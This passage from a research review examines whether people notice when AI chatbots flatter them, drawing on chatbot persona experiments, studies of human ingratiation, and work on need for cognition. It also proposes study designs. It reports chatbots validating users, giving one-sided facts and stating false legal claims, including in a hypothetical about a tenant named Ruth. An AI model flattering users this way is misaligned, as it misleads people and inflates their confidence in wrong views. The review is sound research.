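Two groups then used the personas. In one study, 200 participants discussed content moderation, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the other, 198 participants each drafted two emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. The ratings below come from the discussions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first persona 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the heavy flatterer. They rated the accuracy-first persona 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. After statistical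 adjustment, the accuracy-first persona scored significantly lower than all three other personas on respect and satisfaction, and significantly lower than the default on trust. The default did not differ significantly from either flatterer on any of the three measures.

One would expect this if users treat ordinary agreeableness as neutral. Half of the participants used chatbots daily. If someone's usual chatbot accepts their framing half the time, one that accepts it a fifth of the time may well seem disrespectful, while one that accepts it nearly three quarters of the time may seem much like usual.

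But the result has other explanations. The questionnaire had no question about flattery, so participants may have noticed it in the heavy flatterer and not minded. The study could also have missed a modest difference between the default and the flatterers, because it had about 50 people per persona and average ratings were above 4 out of 5. The accuracy-first persona had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, so participants may have disliked its curtness more than its disagreement. Being contradicted is also unpleasant, whatever people are used to. Participants were less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first persona, compared with 4% with the default. Its candour had no visible benefit in the email study either, where people who worked with it added more words when they revised, but their final emails were not detectably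 better.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people that tested more directly whether people see an agreeing chatbot as biased. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the set-up. In the first experiment, participants talked about gun control with GPT-4o, which validated their view, challenged it or had no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and separated chatbots that supplied facts from those that only validated or disagreed.

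Participants viewed the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. The disagreeing chatbots did have instructions to question participants' beliefs, but the agreeing ones were just as slanted in the other direction. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and people 4 points more certain of them. In the third experiment, validation, the conspicuous part of the flattery, accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat. One-sided facts accounted for the more extreme attitudes, and users could have noticed that slant only by thinking of the facts the chatbot had left out.

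These ratings suggest that the neutral point is instead the user's own opinion. Someone who believes that gun control plainly works will think a chatbot that agrees is simply accurate. If the neutral point comes from habit, newcomers to chatbots should notice flattery more readily than daily users, and everyone should get better at noticing it after a few months with chatbots that are more candid by default. If it comes from people's own opinions, neither chatbot experience nor a more candid default should make much difference. Naveed and Fain's data can't show which explanation is right, since only eight of their 200 discussion participants had never used a chatbot.

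Both explanations may be partly right, and they fit the other evidence that people fail to notice when a chatbot is agreeing with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the vast majority of participants could not distinguish the response styles of a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants mentioned objectivity about equally often for flattering and unflattering chatbots.

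### Where a trait could make a difference

A trait can help someone notice flattery only if the conversation contains a sign of it. The chatbot's false sentence about the law contains no such sign, so however attentive or thoughtful Ruth is, she needs to know the law or look it up. She also cannot tell from her own conversation that the chatbot would have backed her landlord too. A curious or distrustful person might be more likely to check, but that would be a difference in behavior rather than in noticing.

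Nearly anyone can notice lavish praise, so people differ mostly in how much of it they accept before they object. A study that relies on a gushing chatbot would therefore tend to pick up traits that make people readier to call something flattery.

That leaves the flattery in between, which is visible but easy to miss. Ruth could work out that the reply leaves out her flatmate, because she knows the flatmate signed the lease, but not that it leaves out a court ruling she has never heard of. Someone who habitually looks for the other side of a question should be better than most people at noticing the first kind of omission, but no better at noticing the second.

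The best test of whether people notice flattery is probably a chatbot that shifts its stance toward the user's within one conversation without saying so. Its first, balanced answer is still on the screen, so everyone has the same evidence, but people can differ in whether they reread it and whether they credit the change to their own good arguments. Sun and Wang's neutral, shifting chatbot came close to this test. They also asked participants how familiar they were with language models but used the answers only as a statistical control, so their results don't show whether more experienced users were better at seeing the shift.

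## How flattered people and onlookers judge flattery

If Ruth's flatmate reads the chatbot's reply over her shoulder, they both see the word "powerful", but only Ruth wrote the letter. Psychologists have compared people in these two positions since at least 1968, when Jones, Stires and colleagues published *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders*. Ingratiation is behaviour meant to win someone's liking, including praise, agreement and favours, and the target is the person it is aimed at. People who use a chatbot alone are targets, whereas the readers who rated conversations for the Social Sycophancy Scale were onlookers. If targets and onlookers judge flattery differently, results from one group may not hold for the other.

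### The ingratiator's dilemma

Edward Jones, the American psychologist whose 1964 book on ingratiation shaped the field, described its central problem, the ingratiator's dilemma. People generally flatter someone because they want something, such as a loan or a good grade. The more they stand to gain, the more they need to be liked, but the more reason everyone has to doubt what they say. An employee who badly wants a promotion has more to gain from praising the boss than a visitor does, but the visitor's praise is more convincing.

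The dilemma is milder in practice because targets often don't notice the flattery. According to Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, observers easily recognise flattery aimed at someone of higher status, since the flatterer's dependence alerts them to a possible ulterior motive. Targets are less suspicious, and many flatterers don't realise they are flattering. Jones thought of the two as unwitting conspirators: the flatterer gets a favour, the target feels good, and neither has much reason to question the flattery.

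Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined 69 studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of the flatterer's performance and a significantly larger one on liking. *Political Skills which Increase Income* lists the results by tactic. Flattery improved evaluations by 0.31 standard deviations and agreeing with the target's opinions by 0.23, while doing favours had almost no effect (0.05). If ratings follow bell curves, an effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the ratings of flatterers are above the average rating of people who don't flatter. Praise and agreement, the two main components of machine flattery, therefore both work between people, but their effects are modest.

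Gordon also found that the effect depended on whether the target or an onlooker was judging. Cavazza and Guidetti review this and later work in *Captatio Benevolentiae* and conclude that one-to-one flattery tends to make the target appreciate the flatterer, but may have a weaker or even harmful effect on bystanders.

Ingratiation worked less well when targets recognised it, but it still worked somewhat. In studies outside the laboratory, the average effect was negative. The difference between laboratory and field studies was no longer significant once Gordon controlled for how transparent the ingratiation was, which suggests that people recognise ingratiation more easily in real life than in a short experiment with a stranger.

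Flattery was also by far the best tactic for people dealing with their superiors, the situation in which onlookers are most suspicious. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports five experiments on how onlookers judge such behaviour. Onlookers found someone who was likeable towards superiors and unpleasant to subordinates extremely dislikeable and slimy. Pleasantness towards superiors made them suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasantness towards subordinates confirmed the suspicion. They noticed the pattern however much time they had to process the information.

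Their expectation also led them to see the pattern where it did not exist. In one of the experiments, participants wrongly perceived a person as more likeable towards superiors than towards others. The suspicion has limits, however. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), 129 people rated 20 behaviours, and they rated the likeable ones more moderately if they were aimed at superiors. They seem to have discounted the kindness because it might be self-interested.

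### Why targets believe what onlookers doubt

One explanation is vanity, which Vonk argued for in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002). People want to believe good things about themselves, and a compliment only helps if they take it as sincere. Onlookers get no such benefit from believing a compliment to someone else, so they are freer to question it. On this account, Ruth may be just as good a judge as her flatmate, but she has a reason to stop thinking once she reaches a conclusion she likes.

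Another explanation is that targets are too busy to think of what they know about persuasion. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea of this "persuasion knowledge" in 1994. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, it includes beliefs about persuaders' goals, the tactics they use, and whether those tactics are effective and appropriate. Someone can know that salespeople flatter customers and still not think of it while a salesperson is talking.

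In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) tested when people apply what they know about persuasion. They varied how easily an ulterior motive came to mind, and compared targets, who were busy with the encounter, with onlookers, who had attention to spare. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, a salesperson flattered a shopper either before the purchase, when the motive was obvious, or after it.

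| Timing of the compliment | Busy targets | Onlookers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| After the purchase | More inclined to find the salesperson sincere | More suspicious than the targets |

Campbell and Kirmani explain the difference by dividing the judgment into two steps. People automatically form a first impression, for example that the salesperson seems nice. Then they correct it if they think of a reason for the niceness, such as a commission. The correction takes mental effort, so a busy person may not make it unless the reason is obvious.

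The table alone can't rule out vanity, because the targets were both busy and flattered. Two further results support the busyness explanation. Reminding people of ulterior motives in an unrelated task made busy targets more suspicious, although the compliment was no less pleasant to believe. Distracting people from persuasion could keep even unbusy onlookers from becoming suspicious. Vanity could still lead people to believe a compliment whenever the motive is doubtful enough to ignore. A shopper who has just heard "they only want your money" would find it harder to settle on a comforting interpretation.

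The onlookers were more suspicious than the targets, but their greater suspicion may have been mistaken. A salesperson who praises someone's purchase after the customer has paid may well mean it.

Lorraine Chan's *Christmas Clerks Beware* (2006) reports an experiment that found this kind of mistake in targets too. Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke had 102 students buy sunglasses at a campus kiosk. The clerk told them the glasses looked good on them either before they paid, after they paid, or not at all. The students distrusted the flattering clerks even when the compliment came after the sale and obviously served no selling purpose. This contradicts the idea that targets relax when they see no motive for the flattery. The researchers call the reaction a "sinister attribution error" and think it can be automatic.

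The most likely explanation for the conflicting findings is that many shoppers distrust salespeople as a rule and don't need to work out a motive each time. In a 2003 survey that Lorraine Chan cites, only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents. Busy people can apply this rule without effort, but they can't use it to tell honest compliments from dishonest ones. Whether people have a similar rule about chatbots probably depends on what they have heard about chatbots.

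### Praise that works on people who dismiss it

The experiments described so far measured what people concluded about the flatterer. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology suspected that people could still react favourably even when their conclusion was unfavourable. *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010) distinguishes explicit attitudes, which people consciously control, from implicit ones, which arise automatically and outside awareness.

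Researchers gave participants a leaflet from a new department store that praised the reader's fashion sense. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised it as flattery meant to sell clothes. The university's own summary, HKUST (2010), explains that to separate immediate attitudes from considered ones, the researchers gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the store and let others take as long as they wanted. Those with five seconds rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably.

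By itself, this could just mean that people need more than five seconds to discount a compliment. A second experiment shows that the effect can last. Participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. If the stores were otherwise about equally attractive, those who chose immediately had discounted the flattery almost completely, and much of that correction had worn off by the third day.

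Chan and Sengupta attribute this to the implicit attitude, which they expect to dominate once people no longer have their considered judgement in mind. A simpler possibility is that people forgot why they distrusted the store before they forgot that they liked it. Either way, noticing the flattery largely stopped helping after an afternoon. The evidence is fairly thin. According to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, one of the studies had 55 students, whom the researchers asked again about their attitudes and purchase plans after three days. A decision about a coupon is also minor, so people had little reason to remember their doubts.

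Participants' implicit attitudes also predicted whether they expected to shop at the store or join its club better than their explicit attitudes did. When they read that the store was expensive and had a limited range, their explicit attitudes became less favorable but their implicit ones did not. Ruth could likewise laugh at "powerful" and still have a vague sense days later that the letter is good. A researcher who asks about trust immediately after a flattering chat may therefore overestimate how well noticing protects people.

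### Onlookers have biases of their own

Onlookers don't share the flattered person's wish to believe a compliment, and they may want to disbelieve it. In four experiments reported in *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta had participants watch a salesperson pay another customer a seemingly sincere compliment on their dress sense. Participants' immediate reactions to the salesperson were negative, and more so when the customer was similar to them (HKUST, 2016). The researchers attribute this to envy, since people compare themselves most readily with those who resemble them. The bias did not appear in participants' considered judgements.

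The observers' envy even helped the salesperson. Participants who heard someone else praised for her style became more willing to buy a stylish, expensive pair of jeans instead of a cheaper, less stylish pair, especially after a delay. Onlookers can therefore dislike a flatterer and still be influenced by the flattery.

Onlookers are also influenced by how the target responds to flattery. In an experiment that Fortune (2016) describes, participants played newcomers to a job and saw an employee either ingratiate himself with a supervisor or behave normally. If the supervisor then called the employee a "good guy" and indicated that they worked well together, the ingratiation had almost no effect on the newcomers' impression of him. They apparently took the supervisor's warmth as evidence that he deserved it. Similarly, if a user shares a chat with friends and tells them the bot was really helpful,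 they may be less critical than a stranger would be.

Onlookers can also think less of a flattered person who approves of the flatterer. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found across 13 studies with 4,612 participants that people often saw leaders who granted favours to flatterers as naive, which harmed their impression of the leader and the organisation. These observers may have reacted differently from the newcomers because they saw leaders hand out rewards, while the newcomers saw a supervisor express liking.

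Onlookers are not always suspicious of flattery. Cavazza and Guidetti had 63 Italian students read a speech by a fictitious candidate for a student post. In two versions, the candidate said he had always valued the students of the department he was addressing, either the reader's own or another. Readers whose department he praised rated him significantly higher than those who read a speech without the compliment. Ratings from readers who saw him praise another department fell in between, and suspicion of his motives did not differ between the groups. A second experiment used a political candidate who addressed university students or farmers. Together, the experiments found that flattery improved the candidate's image among both the people he praised and the onlookers.

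This result is hard to reconcile with Jones's dilemma, because a candidate has an obvious motive to flatter voters. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that onlookers took the compliment as a sign of the candidate's kindness. Praising a whole department may also provoke less envy than telling one customer that she has wonderful taste.

Onlookers are therefore better placed to notice flattery, but the experiments don't show that they are more accurate. They are suspicious when they see a dependent flatterer or an enviable target, whether or not the praise is deserved. In the terms used earlier for readers A and B, an onlooker may have a higher d′ than the target or only a lower threshold, and researchers have rarely collected the false-alarm data needed to tell which.

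### When the flatterer is a machine

Whether a favor or compliment between people counts as ingratiation depends on the motive. In Vonk's encyclopedia entry, helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car later, and otherwise it is just help. A machine's praise or agreement counts as flattery when it is unwarranted, so asking what the flatterer wants, as onlookers do with a colleague, may not help them judge a chatbot.

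Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether people respond to flattery from a computer. In the study, 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise presented as sincere, some received flattery, meaning praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received generic feedback. Compared with the generic feedback group, the flattered group felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer and the interaction. Their responses were similar to those of the people whose praise was presented as sincere.

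With about 14 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly one standard deviation or more. It is therefore decent evidence that empty praise from a computer beats no praise, but weak evidence that knowing the praise is empty makes no difference. The experiment had no human flatterer, so Fogg and Nass compared their results with earlier research on human flattery to conclude that computers and people have the same general effects.

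People don't treat computers and humans alike in every respect. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a structured conversation by text. Those who believed they were talking to a person did much more to establish a relationship than those who believed they were talking to a computer. But flattery may not need a relationship to work, since compliments worked even when they came from a department store leaflet.

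A chatbot could disarm suspicion because it has no visible motive. Ruth's chatbot has no pay rise or loan of her car to gain, so nothing reminds her of an ulterior motive. Like the shoppers, she is also busy. She has to follow a long answer, think about the landlord and write her next message. By Campbell and Kirmani's account, she would accept the friendly first impression without going on to correct it. The low flagging rate for flattery in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues is compatible with this.

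The company that runs a chatbot has a motive to flatter users, since it gains if they enjoy the chatbot and return. Someone who thinks of that while reading a compliment may become as wary as they would be of a compliment from a shop assistant.

Praise from a chatbot means less if the chatbot praises everyone, but Ruth doesn't see it call the next thousand letters powerful. In Vonk's experiments, the contrast between pleasantness to superiors and rudeness to subordinates gave the slimy employee away. A chatbot has no subordinates and is pleasant to everyone, so it shows no such contrast. Even users who know it praises everyone may take this as a sign of a friendly temperament, much as the Italian students did with the candidate who praised someone else's department.

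Praise can still have an effect when people know it is mass-produced. Every reader of the store's leaflet got the same compliment, and the participants in *Silicon sycophants* knew that the flattery they received ignored their performance. Knowing that praise is mass-produced probably makes people quicker to say they don't believe it, but does much less to stop them enjoying it or warming to its source. A chatbot's lack of a motive to flatter therefore seems more likely to lower people's guard than the mass production of its praise is to raise it. This is an inference from shops and a small experiment on 1990s computers, and nobody seems to have varied motive and mass production separately with a modern chatbot.

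Agreement from a chatbot can also look like evidence that the user is right, unlike agreement in most of these experiments. If a colleague agrees with your opinion of the canteen, you just like the colleague a little more, but if an adviser agrees that you may stop paying rent, you also have an apparent reason to believe it. Gordon's finding that ingratiation affects liking more than judgements of performance may therefore understate the danger of a flattering adviser.

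### Self-esteem and other traits

If vanity makes targets accept flattery, self-esteem should affect how readily they accept it, but the direction is unclear. People with low self-esteem may need the compliment more, while those with high self-esteem may find it more believable because it matches what they already think of themselves.

Chan and Sengupta's store leaflet study supports the idea that people who need a boost are easier to sway. Participants who first wrote about a trait they valued in themselves had a lower implicit opinion of the flattering store than those who didn't, and HKUST describes them as unaffected by the flattery. Scientific American reports that the flattery worked better on participants who wrote about something they wanted to change in themselves. But these tasks changed how people felt for a few minutes, and lifelong low self-esteem may have a different effect.

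Self-esteem could even have opposite effects on noticing flattery and on being swayed by it. A confident writer told that a dull letter is powerful may simply agree and see no flattery, while an insecure one may suspect flattery but treasure the compliment anyway. The result may also depend more on the topic than on the person's general self-esteem. The science education publisher JoVE advises that flattery is effective where the target wants approval but isn't fully confident. People often ask chatbots for feedback on such things.

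Traits that help onlookers notice flattery may not help targets. Someone who likes to think problems through has time to look for a motive when reading a stranger's conversation, but in their own conversation they may spend that thinking on the problem they came with. Self-esteem should affect targets' judgments much more than onlookers', because a compliment to someone else doesn't confirm an onlooker's good opinion of themselves. An insecure onlooker might be more prone to envy, though. Gender may also matter, since ingratiation influenced men more than women in Gordon's data.

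A little evidence comes from people whom a chatbot actually flattered. The psychology news site PsyPost reports on a 2026 experiment in which validation made people surer that they had acted rightly and less willing to apologise. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI, so these traits didn't explain them away. Finding out whether the flattery influenced some kinds of people less would require comparing the size of the effects between them.

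In a direct test, the user who had each conversation and a stranger who read it afterwards would both mark the flattering replies. If need for cognition predicted accuracy only among the strangers, researchers would know that they could learn little about people like Ruth from a result found in readers of transcripts.

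## Need for cognition and reflective thinking

People high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, seem well equipped to notice when a chatbot agrees too readily. *When Truth Misleads* (2026), a paper on correcting misinformation, lists six items from the questionnaire psychologists use to measure the trait, including "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun". People rate each statement on a five-point scale, and agreeing that thinking is no fun lowers the score.

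The questionnaire measures motivation, not ability. Someone can enjoy thinking hard without being good at it, and many clever people avoid thinking harder than they have to. Cognitive reflection also involves ability. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) defines it as the tendency and ability to hold back an intuitive, often wrong response and reason before answering. Researchers test it with trick questions such as "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?" Many people think "first", but the answer is second.

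A reflective person can still be stubborn. Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to take evidence against one's own beliefs seriously and to change one's mind. People who agree that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" score low on it. If Ruth scored high on need for cognition and low on actively open-minded thinking, she might happily spend an evening reading about tenancy law and remember only the parts that support her.

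Need for cognition and cognitive reflection can also work together. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Thinking Smart*, studied how 988 people responded to news articles and fact-checks. People high in both traits were more receptive to the fact-checkers' verdicts than other participants. When they saw no counter-evidence, participants tended to judge the articles true. Users flattered by an AI are usually in that position, because they get no fact-check when they are wrong.

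### Why it should help

The argument that need for cognition helps people notice flattery comes from theories of persuasion, particularly Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. In this model, people can respond to a message by thinking through its content, called elaboration, or by relying on a shortcut such as how expert or friendly the source seems. People high in need for cognition elaborate more, so the quality of the arguments should affect them more and the friendliness of the source less.

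The early steps have good support outside research on chatbots. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes very consistent findings, from fields such as advertising, web use and health communication, that people high in need for cognition seek out more information and process it more deeply, while people low in it are more likely to rely on surface cues such as the source's authority or celebrity.

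People who weigh arguments may also be more likely to notice flattery. Ruth's chatbot told her that she had the law right but mentioned no law. If she relied on shortcuts, she would notice only that a knowledgeable-sounding source agreed with her. If she looked for the argument, she would find none, and might wonder whether the chatbot would have agreed with anything she wrote. Du and colleagues also expect users who process a reply carefully to question whether its praise is warranted, and to distrust it if it conflicts with their own experience or with other sources. This is a theoretical prediction that they have not tested.

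People who enjoy mental effort may also be more willing to check whether an AI is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes Reddit users who caught ChatGPT being sycophantic by giving it deliberately flawed reasoning to see whether it would approve. Such tests take some effort, and most people who want help with a letter won't run them.

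### Why it may not

The weak point in this argument is that chatbots seldom agree without giving reasons. If Ruth asked hers why she may withhold the rent, it could easily produce three fluent paragraphs about tenants' rights, and a reader who cares about arguments could admire them. Careful readers also pay attention to one-sided facts, which made attitudes more extreme in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

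Thinking more also doesn't necessarily make people more critical. If they want a message to be true, they can use the extra effort to come up with more reasons to believe it. An effortful thinker who is told that her letter is powerful might reread it, pick out the sentence she thinks made the impression, and recall that a teacher once praised her writing. She would then have better reasons to believe the compliment than someone who just smiled and moved on.

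The same goes for opinions that a chatbot has endorsed. If Ruth spent an hour preparing an answer to every objection her flatmate might raise, she would be much harder to talk out of her plan. Need for cognition affects how much she thinks about the dispute, but whether she considers the landlord's side depends more on open-mindedness.

Du and colleagues suggest that chatbots flatter users who write intuitively or emotionally more, and may flatter those who show deliberation or scepticism less. If so, people high in need for cognition could report less flattery in live conversations because they receive less, even if they are better at spotting it. A study of the trait therefore has to show everyone the same replies.

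### Thinking style and flattering computers

No published study seems to have measured both need for cognition and whether people notice flattery from a chatbot. The closest experiments are more than fifteen years old and used simple computer programs to flatter participants.

Eun-Ju Lee, who also co-wrote the fact-check study, wanted to know whether people respond socially to computers because they see the machine as humanlike, or out of habit, without thinking about the fact that it is a machine. If habit is the reason, a computer's flattery should have less effect on people who think more. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) report that experiments on this question have had mixed results.

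Lee (2010), in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, compared people high and low in "rationality", a preference for analytical thinking closely related to need for cognition. When the computer flattered them, the less analytical people became less likely to accept its suggestions, while the more analytical people showed no such tendency. This is nearly the opposite of what the simple argument predicts, which is that the more analytical people would pull back.

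The result has at least three possible explanations. The analytical people may have judged each suggestion on its merits, which would have been sensible if the compliments were unrelated to whether the suggestions were right. Or they may not have noticed the flattery. Or the less analytical people may have believed the praise, become more confident in their own answers and felt less need for the computer's, in which case their refusals would suggest that the flattery had worked. Acceptance rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

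In another experiment in the same paper, Lee tested whether being wary of flattery takes mental effort. Participants found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they also became more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. When they had to do a second task at the same time, the suspicion and the dismissals disappeared. An earlier experiment by Lee, whose abstract Hazel (2008) reproduced on a blog, also found that flattery made people more suspicious of a computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions.

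The effect of the second task fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy shoppers were less suspicious of a flattering salesperson. But it makes the result for analytical people more puzzling, because if suspicion takes effort, people who like effort should have been more suspicious. So the less analytical people may have refused the suggestions for a reason other than suspicion, such as greater confidence in themselves.

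Whether people notice flattery from an AI system may depend more on their situation than on their need for cognition. For example, a person who loves thinking may notice less flattery when busy than someone who dislikes thinking but has more time.

Analytical people do seem less swayed by another surface cue, a human-sounding voice. In Lee's *The more humanlike, the better?* (2010), participants played a trivia game with a computer that spoke in either a synthetic or a recorded human voice and gave either flattering or generic feedback. The human voice made people rate the computer more highly and follow its suggestions more, but only if they were less analytical or more intuitive. It did not strengthen the effects of flattery. The elaboration account therefore works fairly well for voices, but flattery differs from a pleasant voice because it gives listeners something they would like to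 believe about themselves.

### Wrong advice from an AI

Recent studies have tested whether need for cognition makes people less likely to accept wrong advice, but most of them used AI systems that didn't flatter anyone.

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient that most affected the carbohydrate content and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but in about a quarter of cases it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some versions showed the suggestion and explanation straight away. Others used "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept the advice, for example by having them wait for it. The table shows the results when the AI was wrong, with participants divided by their answers to four need-for-cognition items.

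| When the AI was wrong | Need for cognition | Explanation only | With cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | High | 8% | 29% |
| | Low | 9% | 26% |
| Got the whole answer right | High | 2% | 11% |
| | Low | 3% | 6% |
| Copied the AI's whole wrong answer | High | 39% | 32% |
| | Low | 22% | 19% |

People who worked without AI chose the right ingredient on these questions 49% of the time. When an AI gave them a wrong suggestion and an explanation, people who enjoy thinking did as badly as everyone else.

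Cognitive forcing helped both groups choose the ingredient, but only the high scorers improved significantly on the whole answer. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefited the high scorers more. The evidence for this difference is weak, because a significant improvement in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. From the published figures, the high scorers' extra improvement is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

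The copying rates in *To Trust or to Think* are its hardest result to reconcile with the idea that the trait protects people. Without forcing, high scorers copied the AI's wrong answer in full 17 percentage points more often than low scorers, a gap of more than twice its standard error. They also got 44% of all answers completely right, compared with 25% for low scorers. They probably read the suggestions more carefully and followed them more exactly, whether good or bad. Careful readers of a flattering chatbot might also follow its suggestions more exactly, even when they are wrong.

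Later work does not suggest that need for cognition has a much stronger effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with help from an AI. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) found no significant difference in the accuracy of loan decisions between people high and low in need for cognition. Both groups paid less attention to the AI's information than to the details of the loan.

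A more favourable result comes from a Beijing Normal University study of how 1,000 students dealt with ChatGPT's answers. According to *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, a general willingness to think influenced the students' scepticism more than a wish to check whether particular claims were accurate.

On balance, need for cognition seems to help mainly when something else gets people to stop and think, and a chatbot that agrees with them gives them very little reason to do so.

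### Arguing with a chatbot

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, that argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. In three of the four experiments, all with students, participants also completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion with ten subscales, including need for cognition.

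The higher people scored on need for cognition, the less the adviser persuaded them. Someone one standard deviation above the average was 3.9 percentage points less likely to be won over than an average participant, and their confidence shifted 3.6 points less. After correction for the number of tests, the result for confidence remained significant (p = .009), but the result for being won over narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .054). No other subscale was significantly linked to persuasion after correction.

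The odds that the chatbot would persuade a participant were also about 2.5 times as high when it flattered them in its first message. The flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

The chatbot in these analyses argued against participants' answers, so participants resisted it by keeping their own views. A sycophantic chatbot encourages people to keep their own views. People who are hard to talk out of an opinion could therefore resist a chatbot that argues with them but be very easily misled by a sycophantic one, so these results don't show that thoughtful people resist flattery.

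The association with need for cognition also combines responses to right and wrong advice, so high scorers may have been better at recognising bad arguments or just harder to persuade. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so having just lost several arguments may have affected how much they said they enjoyed thinking.

Jones and colleagues have released their transcripts and data. GPT-4.5, the model used in the three experiments with the questionnaire, flattered people in about 40% of conversations on the questions that all four experiments shared. Researchers could therefore test, without collecting new data, whether the link between flattery and persuasion is weaker among people high in need for cognition. This would still measure only whether people were swayed, not whether they noticed the flattery.

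### A test that would settle it

To find out whether need for cognition helps people notice flattery, researchers would have to measure it, along with cognitive reflection and open-mindedness, before participants see any chatbot. Each participant would then read the same 40 replies, 20 flattering and 20 candid, and flag the ones that seem flattering. Several of the candid replies should agree with a user who is right, or participants could score well by flagging all agreement. From the flags, researchers would calculate each person's d′, which measures how well they distinguish flattering replies from candid ones, and c, which measures how readily they flag replies in general.

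Some of the material needed to study how readers' thinking styles relate to noticing flattery already exists. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* used 16 conversations on moral and personal topics in its second study. Readers filled in a questionnaire about the chatbot's personality, and a few questions about their own thinking would have been easy to add.

A correlation of 0.15 between need for cognition and d′ would be small. About 55% of people with above-average need for cognition would be above average at telling flattery from candour, compared with 45% of the rest. A study would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation at the 5% significance level, and about 460 to have a 90% chance.

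These figures apply to the correlation between the measured scores, and the d′ scores would be noisy. With 20 replies of each kind, a d′ like reader A's has a standard error of about 0.45. If people's true d′ scores also have a standard deviation of about 0.45, half of the variance in the measured scores is noise. The need-for-cognition questionnaire is much more reliable (0.94 for the 18-item version in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*). With these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.15 would show up as about 0.10, and the study would need roughly 740 people to detect it.

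Judging other people's chats is also easier than judging flattery aimed at oneself. People in a second group could each submit a short piece of their own writing and judge comments on it, some candid and some that praise it regardless of quality. If the true correlation were 0.15 among people judging others' chats and zero among the writers, detecting the difference would take about 690 people in each group, even with perfectly reliable scores.

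The other two traits, cognitive reflection and open-mindedness, would help explain any correlation. If need for cognition no longer predicted d′ once the analysis included cognitive reflection, the advantage would come from checking one's first reaction rather than from enjoying thinking. Among the flattered writers, open-mindedness seems the most likely of the three to predict d′, because it is the only one that involves looking for reasons one might be wrong.

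## Sensory-processing sensitivity and other personality traits

Need for cognition can help people only after they notice something in a reply, and some people may notice more than others. Sensory-processing sensitivity is a temperament trait that combines deep processing of sensory information, awareness of subtle details, and a tendency to become overstimulated. The psychologists Elaine and Arthur Aron introduced it in 1997, along with a questionnaire, the Highly Sensitive Person Scale. Estimates of how many people are highly sensitive range from 15% to 30%.

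A person who picks up small changes in tone might also notice when a chatbot's encouragement turns into flattery. No published study seems to have tested this, so the idea rests on perception experiments and several assumptions about how their results apply to chatbots. Researchers have tested broader traits such as agreeableness directly, but they studied who is swayed by flattery rather than who notices it.

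### What the questionnaire measures

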